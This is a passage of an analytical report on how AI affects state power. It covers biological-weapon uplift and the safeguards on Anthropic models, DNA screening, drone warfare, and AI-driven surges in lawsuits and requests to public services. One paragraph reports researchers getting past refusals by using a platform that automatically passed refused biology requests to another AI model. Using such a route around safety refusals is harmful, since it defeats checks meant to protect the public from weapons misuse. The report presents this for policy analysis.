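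Amodei's figure for the same period is higher. By mid-2025, he writes, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models were perhaps "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The trial's range includes a doubling but stops just short of a tripling. But the two figures measure different things. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 lists trials of the model's help with acquiring a weapon, probing by experts, and various virology tasks and questions. Much of this concerns what people and models can work out on paper, where novices are least likely to fail. Anthropic could not rule out a dangerous level of uplift, so it released the model with extra safeguards.

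Anthropic's judgements have since become firmer. Its safety policy now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. On 1 September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 and fell short of CB-2, again "with some uncertainty".

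Claude Opus 5.5 got the same classification three weeks later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. In November Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability.

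The evidence behind these decisions is hard to check. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that most of the case rests on people testing the model and judging its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance inadequate. Such tests take a lot of skilled labour, so they are difficult to repeat for every new model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also records that the company changed its definition of the higher threshold in the summer of 2026, so the June judgement may not have used the same standard as the later ones.

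Most of the argument has been about CB-2, but CB-1 is the threshold that concerns novices, and Anthropic thinks its models have passed it. No public laboratory trial has confirmed this for the 2026 models. If Anthropic is right, the models are no longer too weak to help novices, and preventing that help depends on the safeguards around them.

### How well the safeguards hold

The main safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks answers about biological weapons. Amodei says it accounts for nearly 5% of the cost of running some models, and he fears that companies could drop it to save money, since no law requires one. Classifiers also hinder legitimate work. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that made biology questions about 85% less likely to send users to a weaker model. But in November, Turner's *Do something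 interesting with Fable 5.2* (2026) warned that anyone doing real biology with the newer model would probably run into its restrictions.

A user whose request is blocked on one AI service can try another. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse includes five biology cases, and Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes one in which researchers wanted help with a grant proposal to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. They used an outside platform that automatically passed any refused request to a different AI model. Someone with an open-weight model would not need such a platform.

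All five cases involved researchers, and Anthropic did not accuse any of them of intending harm, so the cases provide little evidence about novices who intend to kill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents its cases as the most notable, not as typical, and a crude request from a beginner would probably have ended in a refusal. The cases do show how hard it is to judge intent when the same work could lead to a vaccine or a weapon.

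### Patience and motive

Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely heard, is that people who could use AI this way may not want to. A disease might infect the attacker, it can't easily be aimed at particular victims, and it doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. The work would also take months, and most disturbed individuals may lack the patience. The trial gives this some support, since 25 of its 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions even though they were paid by the hour.

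Amodei considers it "very flimsy protection" that few people have both the motive and the patience for a biological attack. Some terrorists are extremely patient, as the hijackers of September 2001 were. The types of violence people commit also change for no obvious technological reason. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and then gave way to mass shootings, with killers copying one another. A motive that is rare today could spread the same way, and it only has to lead to one successful attack. Amodei would bet against an attack as soon as one becomes possible, but he sees a serious risk across millions of people over several years.

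A single case would be enough to do great harm, but we can't infer from this how likely one is. The patience objection seems strong when applied to the impulsive loner at the centre of Amodei's argument. It is much weaker when applied to a small, committed group with money and time but no biologist. Aum Shinrikyo had to recruit a virologist. A similar sect today might hope to manage without one, and AI uplift probably matters most in such cases.

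### Screening DNA orders

Whatever AI someone uses, they still need physical materials, which gives defenders another place to intervene. Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order, mostly for ordinary research. Many check who the customer is and compare the order with the sequences of dangerous organisms. This screening is voluntary and inconsistent across the industry, as IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* explains. As DNA gets cheaper to make, the checks become a larger part of the cost.

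In October 2023 Esvelt's team tested the system with the FBI's approval. They ordered DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 companies. The buyer used a false name and claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments. Esvelt told a US Senate committee that 36 of the 38 companies shipped the DNA, together sending enough to make the virus three times over (*Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, 2024). The 36 included 12 of the 13 companies in the industry's own screening consortium, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024). Only one company noticed the danger and asked for proof of biosafety approval.

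Everyone involved had acted legally. The consortium had asked Congress to regulate its members because no authority told them which customers and projects were legitimate. US federal law still did not require screening when Amodei wrote in January 2026. He supports making it compulsory, in addition to safeguards on AI models.

The test showed that the materials were easy to buy, but not that a novice could use them. Esvelt told the senators that many high-school students could now assemble the pieces. The trial in Cambridge casts doubt on that, at least for students without training, because few of its participants completed the DNA task even with a good laboratory and eight weeks. His other claim, that thousands of skilled people could make such a virus, is more plausible. Compulsory screening would hinder both skilled people and novices, even if their AI models had no safeguards.

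### When an epidemic threatens a state

A disease can kill a large part of a population without bringing down its government. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's people, yet in 1349, while the plague was still spreading, the Crown issued a law to limit wages, and its officials later fined people who broke it. The 1918 influenza killed more people than the fighting in the First World War did, but historians mostly attribute the collapse of several empires around that time to the war. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments closed borders, confined people to their homes and paid the wages of private firms' workers, and most kept their authority.

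Liberia came closer to failing with far fewer deaths. Ebola killed about 4,800 people there in 2014 and 2015, roughly one in a thousand. The country already had few doctors, and it lost about one in twelve of its doctors, nurses and midwives. Many people did not believe what the government told them about the disease. When soldiers sealed off a poor district of the capital, residents fought them, and a teenage boy was shot and died. In September 2014 the defence minister told the UN Security Council that the country's national existence was under serious threat. Liberia recovered with extensive foreign help, including nearly 3,000 American troops.

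Comparing England with Liberia suggests that a state's survival depends less on the number of deaths than on whether officials, nurses and soldiers keep coming to work and whether the public trusts them. The same disease is more dangerous to a weak state, and in a worldwide epidemic the countries that might have helped it would be busy with their own sick. An attacking enemy adds to the danger. Smallpox killed the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac and many of his people in 1520, and the following year Hernán Cortés and his local allies took the capital.

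Terrorism has more often strengthened states than destroyed them. The September 2001 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, and the US government responded by creating the Department of Homeland Security and expanding its surveillance powers. The anthrax letters that autumn killed five people and closed a Senate office building for about three months, but Congress kept working. Japan arrested the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo within months of the group's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway and later executed them.

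None of these precedents involved an attacker who could cause repeated pandemics. People endure a natural epidemic partly because they expect it to end. If small groups could keep releasing new diseases, and the police could neither find nor deter them, a government could no longer credibly promise to protect anyone. People would then have less reason to accept its claim to a monopoly of force. A single attack, even a terrible one, would be more likely to leave the state still capable and the public frightened enough to accept preventive surveillance.

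## Cheap drones and the control of territory

Governments have long protected bombers, radars and command posts partly by keeping them far from any border. In June 2025 Ukraine and Israel both attacked such targets with small drones that took off from inside the enemy's country. Commentators have cited these attacks as evidence that cheap aircraft and AI are weakening states' hold on their territory. Accounts differ widely on what the drones destroyed and how much AI contributed.

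### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked four Russian air bases with first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera. Preparation took about 18 months. Ukrainian agents smuggled around 150 drones into Russia, according to *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS. They hid the drones in wooden cabins on cargo trucks and hired Russian drivers, who did not know what they were carrying, to park near the bases. The agents had already left Russia when the cabin roofs opened by remote control and 117 drones took off. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. An attack on a fifth base failed because the explosives went off on the way, according to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025).

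Ukraine's damage figures are probably too high. The Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025* claims 41 destroyed aircraft and losses of more than $7 billion. US officials estimated that up to 20 aircraft were hit and about 10 destroyed, according to Reuters' *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). Janes, a defence intelligence company, compared video of the attack with satellite images and counted 12 aircraft destroyed (one of them a transport plane), two damaged and eight possibly damaged. OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw, could confirm hits on 12 bombers, nearly 10% of the striking power of Russia's long-range aviation, whereas Ukraine had claimed 34%. According to TechRadar's *One year ago, Ukraine launched Operation Spiderweb*, Russia admits to 11 losses, which is close to the independent counts. Russia's damage estimate of $26 million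 is much harder to believe, since these bombers are no longer made.

The exchange was remarkable even by the lower counts. The 117 drones cost $600 to $1,000 each, or at most $117,000 in total, excluding the trucks and a year and a half of secret work.

Human pilots did most of the flying, controlling the drones through Russia's mobile phone networks. Free autopilot software kept the drones stable and could follow a preset route. The SBU says that some drones lost their signal and "switched to performing a mission using artificial intelligence". Ukrainian planners had also studied old Soviet bombers in a museum to find their weak points, and may have used the bombers to train image-recognition software. CSIS found no public confirmation that any drone carried out an AI-guided strike by itself, and CEPA, another American think tank, found no direct evidence that AI steered the drones in their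 final approach. OSW's description of the drones as AI-guided therefore goes further than the public evidence.

### Israel's drones inside Iran

Israel opened its air war on Iran on 13 June with a similar attack on air defences and missile launchers. Press accounts give the number of drones only as "hundreds". FDD's *Israel’s Mossad Smuggled Drone Parts Ahead of ‘Operation Rising Lion’* (2025) reports that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, spent months bringing in the parts by suitcase, truck and shipping container. Other accounts give longer preparation times because they include earlier stages. Israeli officials told ProPublica that the Mossad had planned the attack for more than a year. A former intelligence officer quoted in Euronews' *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack* (2025) described at least three years of groundwork.

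This operation needed many more people on site than Ukraine's did. ProPublica reports that about 70 commandos, recruited in Iran and neighbouring countries and trained for about five months, opened fire with drones and missiles at 3 a.m. A second group attacked the next day.

A senior Israeli official said the commandos had destroyed every anti-aircraft battery they were assigned. Iranian media said the commandos had missed their targets and fled. Israel lost no aircraft in the bombing that followed. This fits the Israeli version better, but Israeli airstrikes in October 2024 had already destroyed much of Iran's air defence. Ynet's *In suitcases and trucks* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the drones also destroyed dozens of missiles before launch. ISW (2025), an American institute that tracks wars, thinks the loss of launchers weakened Iran's first response.

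AI helped mainly with choosing targets. An intelligence officer told the Associated Press that Israel had used it since October 2024 to sift through large amounts of data on people and sites, alongside reports from human spies. None of these accounts describes AI as flying the drones.

### Distance and legitimacy

In *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* (The New Atlantis, Spring 2026), the political scientist Stephen Sims bases a theory of the state's decline on these two attacks. He starts from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz's observation that an attack weakens as it moves deeper into enemy territory, as Napoleon's did in Russia. A large country could therefore assume that anything far inside its borders was safe. Cheap weapons that find their own targets remove this protection, because an enemy only has to get a small device to the right place instead of fighting its way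 in. Small groups, as well as armies, can then target power stations and waterworks. A state that can't protect its people from such attacks loses legitimacy.

Sims expects strong states to survive by watching their people much more closely, and weak ones to decay into "gray zones" where the government exists only in name. Warlords with drones and local support might take over there, or companies backed by a great power might govern, as the Hudson's Bay Company once governed much of what is now Canada. Sims offers this as a thought experiment and allows that none of it may happen.

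The claim about distance is only partly right. The drones had a short range, so someone had to carry them almost to the target, which in Russia took a professional intelligence service 18 months. Distance had also stopped protecting aircraft from raiders long before AI. British commandos blew up German planes on Crete in 1942, and Vietcong mortar crews destroyed American bombers at Bien Hoa in 1964. The Ukrainian raid was new in that the attackers could be in another country when it happened, which makes such an attack much easier to contemplate.

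Neither attack visibly harmed the legitimacy of the government it struck. Russia did not change its position in peace talks the following day, and Iran's leaders were still in power when the airstrikes ended. The attack on Russia did have a practical effect on its air force, which The Insider reports now operates its ageing bombers under conditions that wear them out faster. A single spectacular raid may even rally people behind their rulers, as terrorist attacks often have. Sims's argument is more plausible for places where drone attacks happen every week and nobody expects the police to stop them.

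### Militias, cartels and insurgents

States carried out both June operations, so the operations don't show what smaller groups can do. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks almost any state or militant group could mount a strike like Ukraine's. *What's driving conflict today*, by the conflict monitor ACLED, counts 469 non-state groups (insurgents, militias, gangs and cartels) that used drones in attacks over five years. Of these, 58 did so for the first time in 2025.

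Drone attacks have risen especially steeply in Colombia. ACLED recorded one in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian, while the defence ministry counted none, 61 and 333. Most targeted police, soldiers and rival armed groups. Not every report is reliable. Colombia's president blamed a drone for bringing down a police helicopter, but investigators found that a buried bomb had destroyed it, according to The Brazilian Report's *Is drone warfare becoming the new normal in Latin America?*

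Mexican cartels drop explosives from drones on rivals and security forces, and bury bombs to keep both out of their territory, according to Fortune's *Mexican drug cartels are increasingly using bomb-laden drones and improvised explosive devices* (2026). Estimates of the number of attacks vary, presumably because they count different things. A study cited in Zarate's *Cárteles mexicanos usan drones para lanzar explosivos y transportar drogas* (2026) found about 220 incidents between 2021 and 2025, while Semanario ZETA's *Más de mil ataques con drones en México* (2026) reports more than a thousand attacks.

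African insurgents carried out nearly 60 drone attacks in 2025, almost three times as many as the year before, according to ADF Magazine. Two groups based in Mali, the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM and a separatist group, were responsible for more than half. In April 2026 JNIM used FPV drones in an attack on the Malian town of Sevare. A speaker quoted by APA News thought the attack must have taken at least a year to prepare.

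Rebels have probably come closest to matching Ukraine's raid in Myanmar, where a military government has fought hundreds of armed groups since its coup in 2021. In November 2024 some of these groups attacked an air base and a neighbouring army base at Meiktila with 24 drones. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) reports that the attack took nearly a year to plan and damaged two aircraft and two weapons factories. The rebels lost a dozen drones in the trials and the raid. A non-state group can evidently carry out such an operation, but this one took two-thirds as long to prepare as Ukraine's and did a fraction of the damage.

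These groups have used very little autonomy. They mostly adapt commercial drones made for photography, farming or deliveries, and a person flies each one. In *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026) attribute the rapid spread in Myanmar to parts on general sale, freely available knowledge and improvised workshops. Experts interviewed for Amaya's *Drones are becoming organized crime’s weapon of choice in Latin America* said they knew of no criminal group in the region using even a kamikaze drone, which crashes into its target and explodes. Non-state drone warfare has so far shown much more about the effects of cheap aircraft than about the effects of AI.

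### Jammers, interceptors and supply controls

A jammer drowns out the radio link between a drone and its pilot. The drone may then crash, fly home or hover until its battery runs out. Myanmar's army has installed jammers at almost all of its major bases. The newer ones block four frequency channels at up to 1,000 metres, and most rebel drones can use only three. One small rebel group told ACLED that it went back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones. Jamming also has risks, because a drone that loses contact may still be carrying a bomb. In 2023 one such drone fell on a monastery, destroying it and injuring a novice monk.

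AI could matter most by helping drones resist jamming. A drone that recognises its own target needs no radio link in the last part of its flight, so jamming can't stop it then. A drone that trails a thin fibre-optic cable back to its pilot also avoids jamming, without any AI. DroneSec's *Global Drone Threat Report 2026* (2026) records more fibre-optic drones in 2025 and the appearance of AI-assisted targeting in FPV drones. If both kinds become as easy to buy as a camera drone, governments will lose jamming as one of their more affordable defences.

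Shooting drones down works however they are guided, but the cost varies widely. A Patriot missile costs roughly $4 million, while a quadcopter can cost $1,000. Ukrainian firms make small interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars. A laser uses little more than electricity for each shot, although the equipment is expensive. In 2026, US forces used one to destroy three drones near the Mexican border. Each of these weapons protects only the area around it. Mexico has placed 165 counter-drone systems along its northern border, but an analyst told Amaya that most reports of drones come from inside the country, particularly Sinaloa.

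The Ukrainian drones took off so close to the runways that Russia's air defences had no time to react. CSIS recommends stronger hangars, constant surveillance around bases and measures to stop an enemy using the local mobile network. The last of these can disrupt daily life. Russian authorities have repeatedly cut off mobile internet across whole regions because of drone alerts, leaving people unable to pay by phone or call a taxi.

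Governments can also make drones harder to buy. In September 2024 Myanmar's military asked China to block exports of drone parts to the rebels, and it reportedly ordered the arrest of people selling them inside Myanmar. A farm drone that cost the rebels $3,000 in 2023 cost about $6,250 by 2025, though inflation, a falling currency and closed border crossings explain part of the increase. Supply controls depend on the supplier's cooperation. Drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025, and the Rapid Support Forces militia there gets its drones through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, according to ACLED research cited in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). The Emirates deny arming the militia.

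### Drones in a government's hands

The war in Myanmar shows how a government can catch up with rebels in drone warfare. Rebels began using drones in December 2021 and had carried out more than 2,100 strikes by mid-2025. The drones helped them seize large areas in the north-east, and in one case a town without a firefight. The army then formed a drone unit, obtained training from China and Russia, and copied some of the rebels' designs. By May 2025 it had carried out more than 570 drone strikes, which killed at least 191 people, 158 of them civilians. Its drones slowed a rebel attack on the northern town of Bhamo and helped it retake several villages, while rebel drone attacks declined.

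Drones were especially useful to this government because its troops often deserted and conscription had failed to replace them. A drone operator can do some of the work of a patrol without going near the enemy, so a government with enough drones can keep fighting with few willing soldiers.

Buying in bulk also favours governments. The US military's LUCAS drone costs about $35,000, so a thousand would cost $35 million, less than half the price of one F-35 fighter. Few militias could afford that, and fewer could store, maintain and launch so many. LUCAS drones also have far more autonomy than anything the cartels fly. Ynet's *The first AI war* reports that they divide targets among themselves and attack Iranian radars without guidance from the ground. If jamming becomes useless against the best drones, the states that already own them will probably benefit first.

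ACLED found that government forces took part in 74% of violent events worldwide in 2025, the highest share since its records became global six years earlier. But destroying things from the air is easier than governing. A government can use drones to stop rebels from opening a clinic, but it needs people in the town to open one itself. ACLED doubted that air power would decisively shift the balance on the ground in Myanmar, because the army was stretched across too many fronts.

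### Rule by companies and warlords

Myanmar resembles Sims's prediction in that armed groups govern territory the state has lost, and airstrikes on clinics, markets and schools make it hard for them to govern well. However, a coup and a long history of ethnic conflict broke the country apart, and drones mainly affected the course of the war afterwards. Mexico is a less convincing example. Cartels there use drones to hold territory, but killings have fallen nationwide, which President Claudia Sheinbaum presents as proof that the government's strategy is working.

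Haiti is the best test of the prediction about companies. Its gangs took most of the capital with ordinary guns. In 2025 the prime minister set up a task force that attacks them with explosive drones. The government also signed a contract with Vectus Global, run by Erik Prince, the founder of the military contractor Blackwater. The US ambassador confirmed that the contract covers supplying drones, according to JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says*. The government has not disclosed the task force's mandate or membership. Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 people killed in 141 operations between March 2025 and January 2026, including 17 children and at least 43 adults who reportedly belonged to no gang.

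In Reuters' *Trump ally Erik Prince plans to keep personnel in Haiti* (2025), Prince described a ten-year agreement under which his company, Vectus, would fight the gangs and then help to tax goods coming in from the Dominican Republic. A person familiar with the plans gave Coto (2025) a more modest account, of nearly 200 personnel on a one-year deal. In both accounts Vectus works for the government, unlike the Hudson's Bay Company, which made and enforced its own laws. But if Prince's account is right and the tax plan goes ahead, Haiti's government will rely on one foreign company for both armed force and part of its revenue, and will find that company hard to dismiss.

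## Courts, regulators and tax offices facing AI-equipped citizens and firms

A state can also weaken without anyone attacking it. People take disputes to court and pay their taxes partly because they expect officials to decide fairly and reasonably quickly. Officials keep up partly because dealing with them is tedious. Someone who thinks her home is in the wrong tax band has to find the rules, gather evidence and write a letter, and many people in her position never bother. Governments rely on this. Britain's welfare ministry, for example, budgets according to how many entitled people have claimed in the past.

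AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, remove much of the effort of making requests to government. A writer for Computer Weekly estimated that using an agent to write and submit a council tax appeal would have cost about 12p, but an official still has to read the appeal. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses "agentic flooding" for cases where AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a service, substantially straining it.

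Even a modest rise in cases can cause long delays. Suppose an office can decide 1,000 cases a month and receives 950. If AI raises that number by a fifth, to 1,140, the backlog grows by 140 a month, and after a year a new applicant waits about seven weeks longer. Longer letters also cause delays, because officials get through fewer of them.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

The best-documented example comes from the US federal courts, where anyone can file a civil case without a lawyer for $405. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases involving someone without a lawyer stayed at about 11% for almost two decades, then rose quickly.

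| Measure | Average before capable AI | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with a self-represented party | About 11% | 16.8% |
| Self-represented cases filed in a year | 23,210 | 41,490 |
| Docket entries per self-represented case in its first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Docket entries per case with lawyers in its first 180 days | 18.2 | 22.5 |

By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158% more docket entries (motions, responses, orders and hearings recorded by the court) per court than before, because there were nearly twice as many cases and each generated about 1.4 times as many entries.

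Almost all the extra cases came from plaintiffs, mostly in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is setting out the facts in a clear document. There was no such rise in patent and securities cases, which need sustained expertise. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year since 2019. It flagged one of the 800 filed before 2023 and 18% of those filed in early 2026. The sample included complaints by lawyers and underrepresented those by people without lawyers, so the 18% figure probably understates how often self-represented plaintiffs use AI.

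The courts have coped so far. About the same share of self-represented cases end within 180 days as before the pandemic. Judges dismissed 63% of the cases that ended in that time, compared with about 60% before, and outright wins remained below 1%. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a very similar rise in self-represented plaintiffs, from 11.33% to 16.94%, and concluded that repeat litigants do not fully explain the AI-style complaints. According to the paper, AI may help more people get into court without necessarily helping them win.

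Courts have little capacity to handle more cases. Only Congress can create federal judgeships, and interim guidance bars judges from drafting opinions with AI. Many of the new cases are in areas where the federal government is often the defendant, and Shah and Levy fear that its agencies will build up a backlog of lawsuits they cannot answer in time.

### How much of the rise AI explains

Everyone gained access to the same AI models at the same time, so Shah and Levy have no comparison group and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that they overlook household debt and federal agencies' retreat from suing on the public's behalf. By October 2025, the US consumer-finance regulator had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions. Self-represented filings also rose after the 2008 financial crisis, long before chatbots.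 Georgetown Law reports a 42% rise between 2008 and 2012, while a court researcher quoted in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* gives a figure of nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013.

Debt is a weak explanation for the recent rise. People who fall behind on their bills usually end up in court as defendants, and the number of cases in which only the defendant was self-represented fell slightly. Cuts to federal enforcement are a better explanation, since they leave people to bring their own claims, but they can't explain the jump to 14.5% in the year to September 2024, which came before them. AI probably accounts for a considerable part of the increase, though nobody knows how much.

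Georgetown Law also objects to describing these plaintiffs as a burden. Losses fell from 19% to 13% of their resolved cases, and settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, so some people may be getting money they were owed. If so, the courts are busier because they are reaching people they used to exclude. Georgetown Law worries more about companies that file debt claims in bulk and win when the debtor doesn't respond, since AI lets them file even more.

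### Objections to planning applications

English councils invite public comments before deciding planning applications. Residents can now buy AI-written objections. The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning* lists one service at £45 and another at £99. Peters's *Drowning in AI tide* reports that an AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single application in Manchester in 2025. Councils weigh the grounds of an objection rather than the number of objectors, but someone has to read the letters to check whether any raises a new point.

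In *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don’t exist*, Murray describes a property company's chief executive who pleaded guilty to using AI to invent neighbours opposed to a London nightclub. The court gave him a conditional discharge and ordered him to pay £85 and a small surcharge, which will do little to deter a developer with millions at stake.

Outside such campaigns, the published increases in requests for official information are modest, at 6% in a year at Telford and Wrekin Council and 7% at Merton. Even so, Telford's response rate slipped. The ICO, Britain's information regulator, notes in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) that some requests take longer to answer because they misquote the law.

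Officials can use AI too, but it has sped up their reading much more than their decisions. Planners in Cambridge tested a program called PlanAI on three consultations. It summarised them in 16 minutes, compared with 18.5 hours by hand, according to *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) from England's housing ministry, MHCLG. Councils that tried it later found it useful for large volumes of responses but no replacement for planning officers, and people still had to check its work, according to MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026).

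### Keeping people out or working faster

Schmitz and colleagues looked for similar surges in 12 countries. They began with 2,288 services and kept the 84 where officials or a reputable outside source blamed AI. Officials blamed AI in 58 of these cases. Only 25 cases have figures for the number of requests over time, and some of those rises began before ChatGPT, so Schmitz and colleagues cannot say how common flooding is or how much of it AI causes.

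Some of the worst strain is in Germany's social courts, which hear disputes about benefits. Several of these courts largely blame AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025, and some of the letters they receive run to more than 4,000 pages. Across the survey, though, the strain has been moderate, and Schmitz and colleagues think governments can probably stop most floods of submissions.

The quickest way to reduce AI-driven demand on public services is to make applying harder again. Australia considered bringing back fees for information requests, and Japanese officials blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. Fees and compulsory appointments mostly deter people who are poor or bad with forms, the people AI had made it easier to help. Hiring staff or redesigning a service avoids this but takes money and often years. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems*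 (2026) suggests fairer ways to ration officials' time, such as giving priority to requests that benefit the public, or drawing lots among applicants above a certain score. Publishing the answer to one request can also save other people from asking for the same information.

A government that protects itself with fees and delays keeps operating but becomes less useful. People who can afford a private alternative have more reason to choose one.

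### Hammond's forecast

Samuel Hammond, who co-wrote *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, predicted much of this in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays for the Foundation for American Innovation. (Schmitz's co-author is a different Hammond.) The series begins with a thought experiment about glasses that let anyone see through walls and clothes. People could lose their modesty, line their walls with lead, or let the state inspect everyone's glasses. A general promise not to look would fail, because each person gains by looking whatever the others do.

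Hammond thinks AI resembles these glasses because it extracts information that was always present but too faint to use. It can identify people by their walk or work out what they type from the sound of the keys. Hammond also mentions detecting lies from a photograph of a face with over 93% accuracy. But if one traveller in 100 is lying and the test is 93% accurate for both liars and honest people, about 88% of the people it flags will be innocent.

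The essays compare AI to the printing press, which helped English dissenters find one another before and during the Civil War of the 1640s. Controls on printing broke down in 1641, not in 1643, when Hammond says they all but collapsed and when Parliament tried to restore licensing. The press had been in England since 1476, so it cannot by itself explain a war that began in 1642, and Hammond accepts that the causes were complex. Printing later helped governments build the modern nation state, so the comparison, if it holds, suggests a dangerous transition rather than the end of the state.

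In the second essay, Hammond explains the size of government by transaction costs, the costs of making bargains and checking that people keep them. Railways and telegraphs made it easier for American politicians to monitor distant officials in the nineteenth century, and the federal bureaucracy grew. Although AI should enlarge government by the same reasoning, Hammond expects liberal governments to weaken relative to society, because constitutions limit what they can monitor and private firms adopt AI faster. Governments that see this happening will be tempted to respond with totalitarian controls.

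Hammond's third essay imagines what happens if the US government barely changes. In the early 2030s, regulators lose track of the economy, and AI tax advisers make their clients' affairs too complicated to audit. Lawsuits overwhelm the courts, so companies take disputes to private AI arbitrators. After 2040, private cities provide their own security and much of the country is lawless. Hammond calls the scenario informed speculation.

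Hammond's main precedent is New York, where taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to 10% in five years as people switched to apps such as Uber. Hammond thinks this moved control of the market from a public commission to private platforms. But the same commission licenses Uber's drivers, and in 2018 the city belatedly limited the number of cars and set minimum pay. Private arbitrators also depend on the state, because a winner whose opponent refuses to pay has to ask a court to enforce the award. Private services could take over much of a government's work before they threatened its monopoly of force.

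### What officials can see

Bullock and colleagues describe a "legibility arms race" between governments trying to see what people do and people trying to hide it. AI could let officials analyse payments, messages and camera footage as they come in. It could also help people create false identities and complicated chains of companies. Even if nobody hid anything, billions of AI agents could do more business than a government can follow. Digital payments have already helped countries such as India shrink their black markets, while Bitcoin gave money launderers a new method.

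AI could strengthen the state against some people while helping others evade it. An employee whose wages go into a bank account is already easy to monitor, and AI makes it easier. Someone who owns 40 companies can pay for AI that sets up another 400, making their finances harder to trace. US tax audits show a similar imbalance. An automated system has singled out claims for a tax credit for low-paid workers because those returns are simple enough for it to check, and as a result Black single mothers have been audited disproportionately often. Bullock and colleagues hope that better AI will be able to handle rich people's returns. If it can't, the state could become despotic towards people on ordinary wages and nearly absent for the very rich.

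Cheap monitoring also changes how much law a government can enforce. Police usually look at camera footage after somebody reports a crime, whereas AI could watch every camera all the time. Governments could then punish more breaches of existing rules and make rules about things they couldn't check before. Private landlords and employers could do the same on their own property, which would strengthen them relative to the state.

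### Perfect enforcement and automated officials

Many laws are tolerable because nobody enforces them fully. Bullock and colleagues give the example of drivers who slow down at an empty junction without quite stopping, which is illegal but which police mostly ignore. In 2022 the US road-safety regulator made Tesla recall its self-driving software for doing the same thing. Tesla had deliberately programmed the software to roll through some empty junctions at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Bullock and colleagues wrongly say it learned this from recordings of human drivers. The correction makes their example stronger, because the regulator could object to a written rule and have it removed from nearly 54,000 cars at once.

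Perfect enforcement against individuals could become oppressive even if every law were sensible. Almost everyone breaks some minor rule, so a government with a complete record of violations could find a reason to punish almost any critic. It could also overload the state, since drivers with AI agents could appeal against every fine. Bullock and colleagues see one benefit in strict enforcement, because it would expose outdated laws and push legislators to change them.

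Overloaded governments could automate the work of their officials. Bullock and colleagues expect "artificial bureaucrats" that could handle complex cases as well as a person can, and much faster. Governments could then answer AI-written claims as quickly as they arrived. But nobody can punish a program for a bad decision, and if many agencies use the same model, they will all make the same mistakes. Australia's Robodebt scheme did serious damage with much simpler software. Between 2015 and 2019, it sent hundreds of thousands of people unlawful demands to repay welfare benefits.

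Human review would catch some errors, but if an official had to examine every decision carefully, the queue would return. If nobody did, whoever wrote the system's instructions would control the whole agency. Bullock and colleagues consider this concentration of control incompatible with a free society. Automation could also weaken a state, because an agency that replaces its staff with a model rented from a company may be unable to work if the company withdraws the model.

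### The Sovereign Individual

Forecasts that technology will dissolve the state date back to at least the 1990s. In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg predicted that the internet would let people move their wealth beyond any government's reach. They expected private digital money to replace national currencies and income tax to become uncollectable. Desperate governments, they warned, would then "turn nasty", confiscating property and even holding people hostage for their money.

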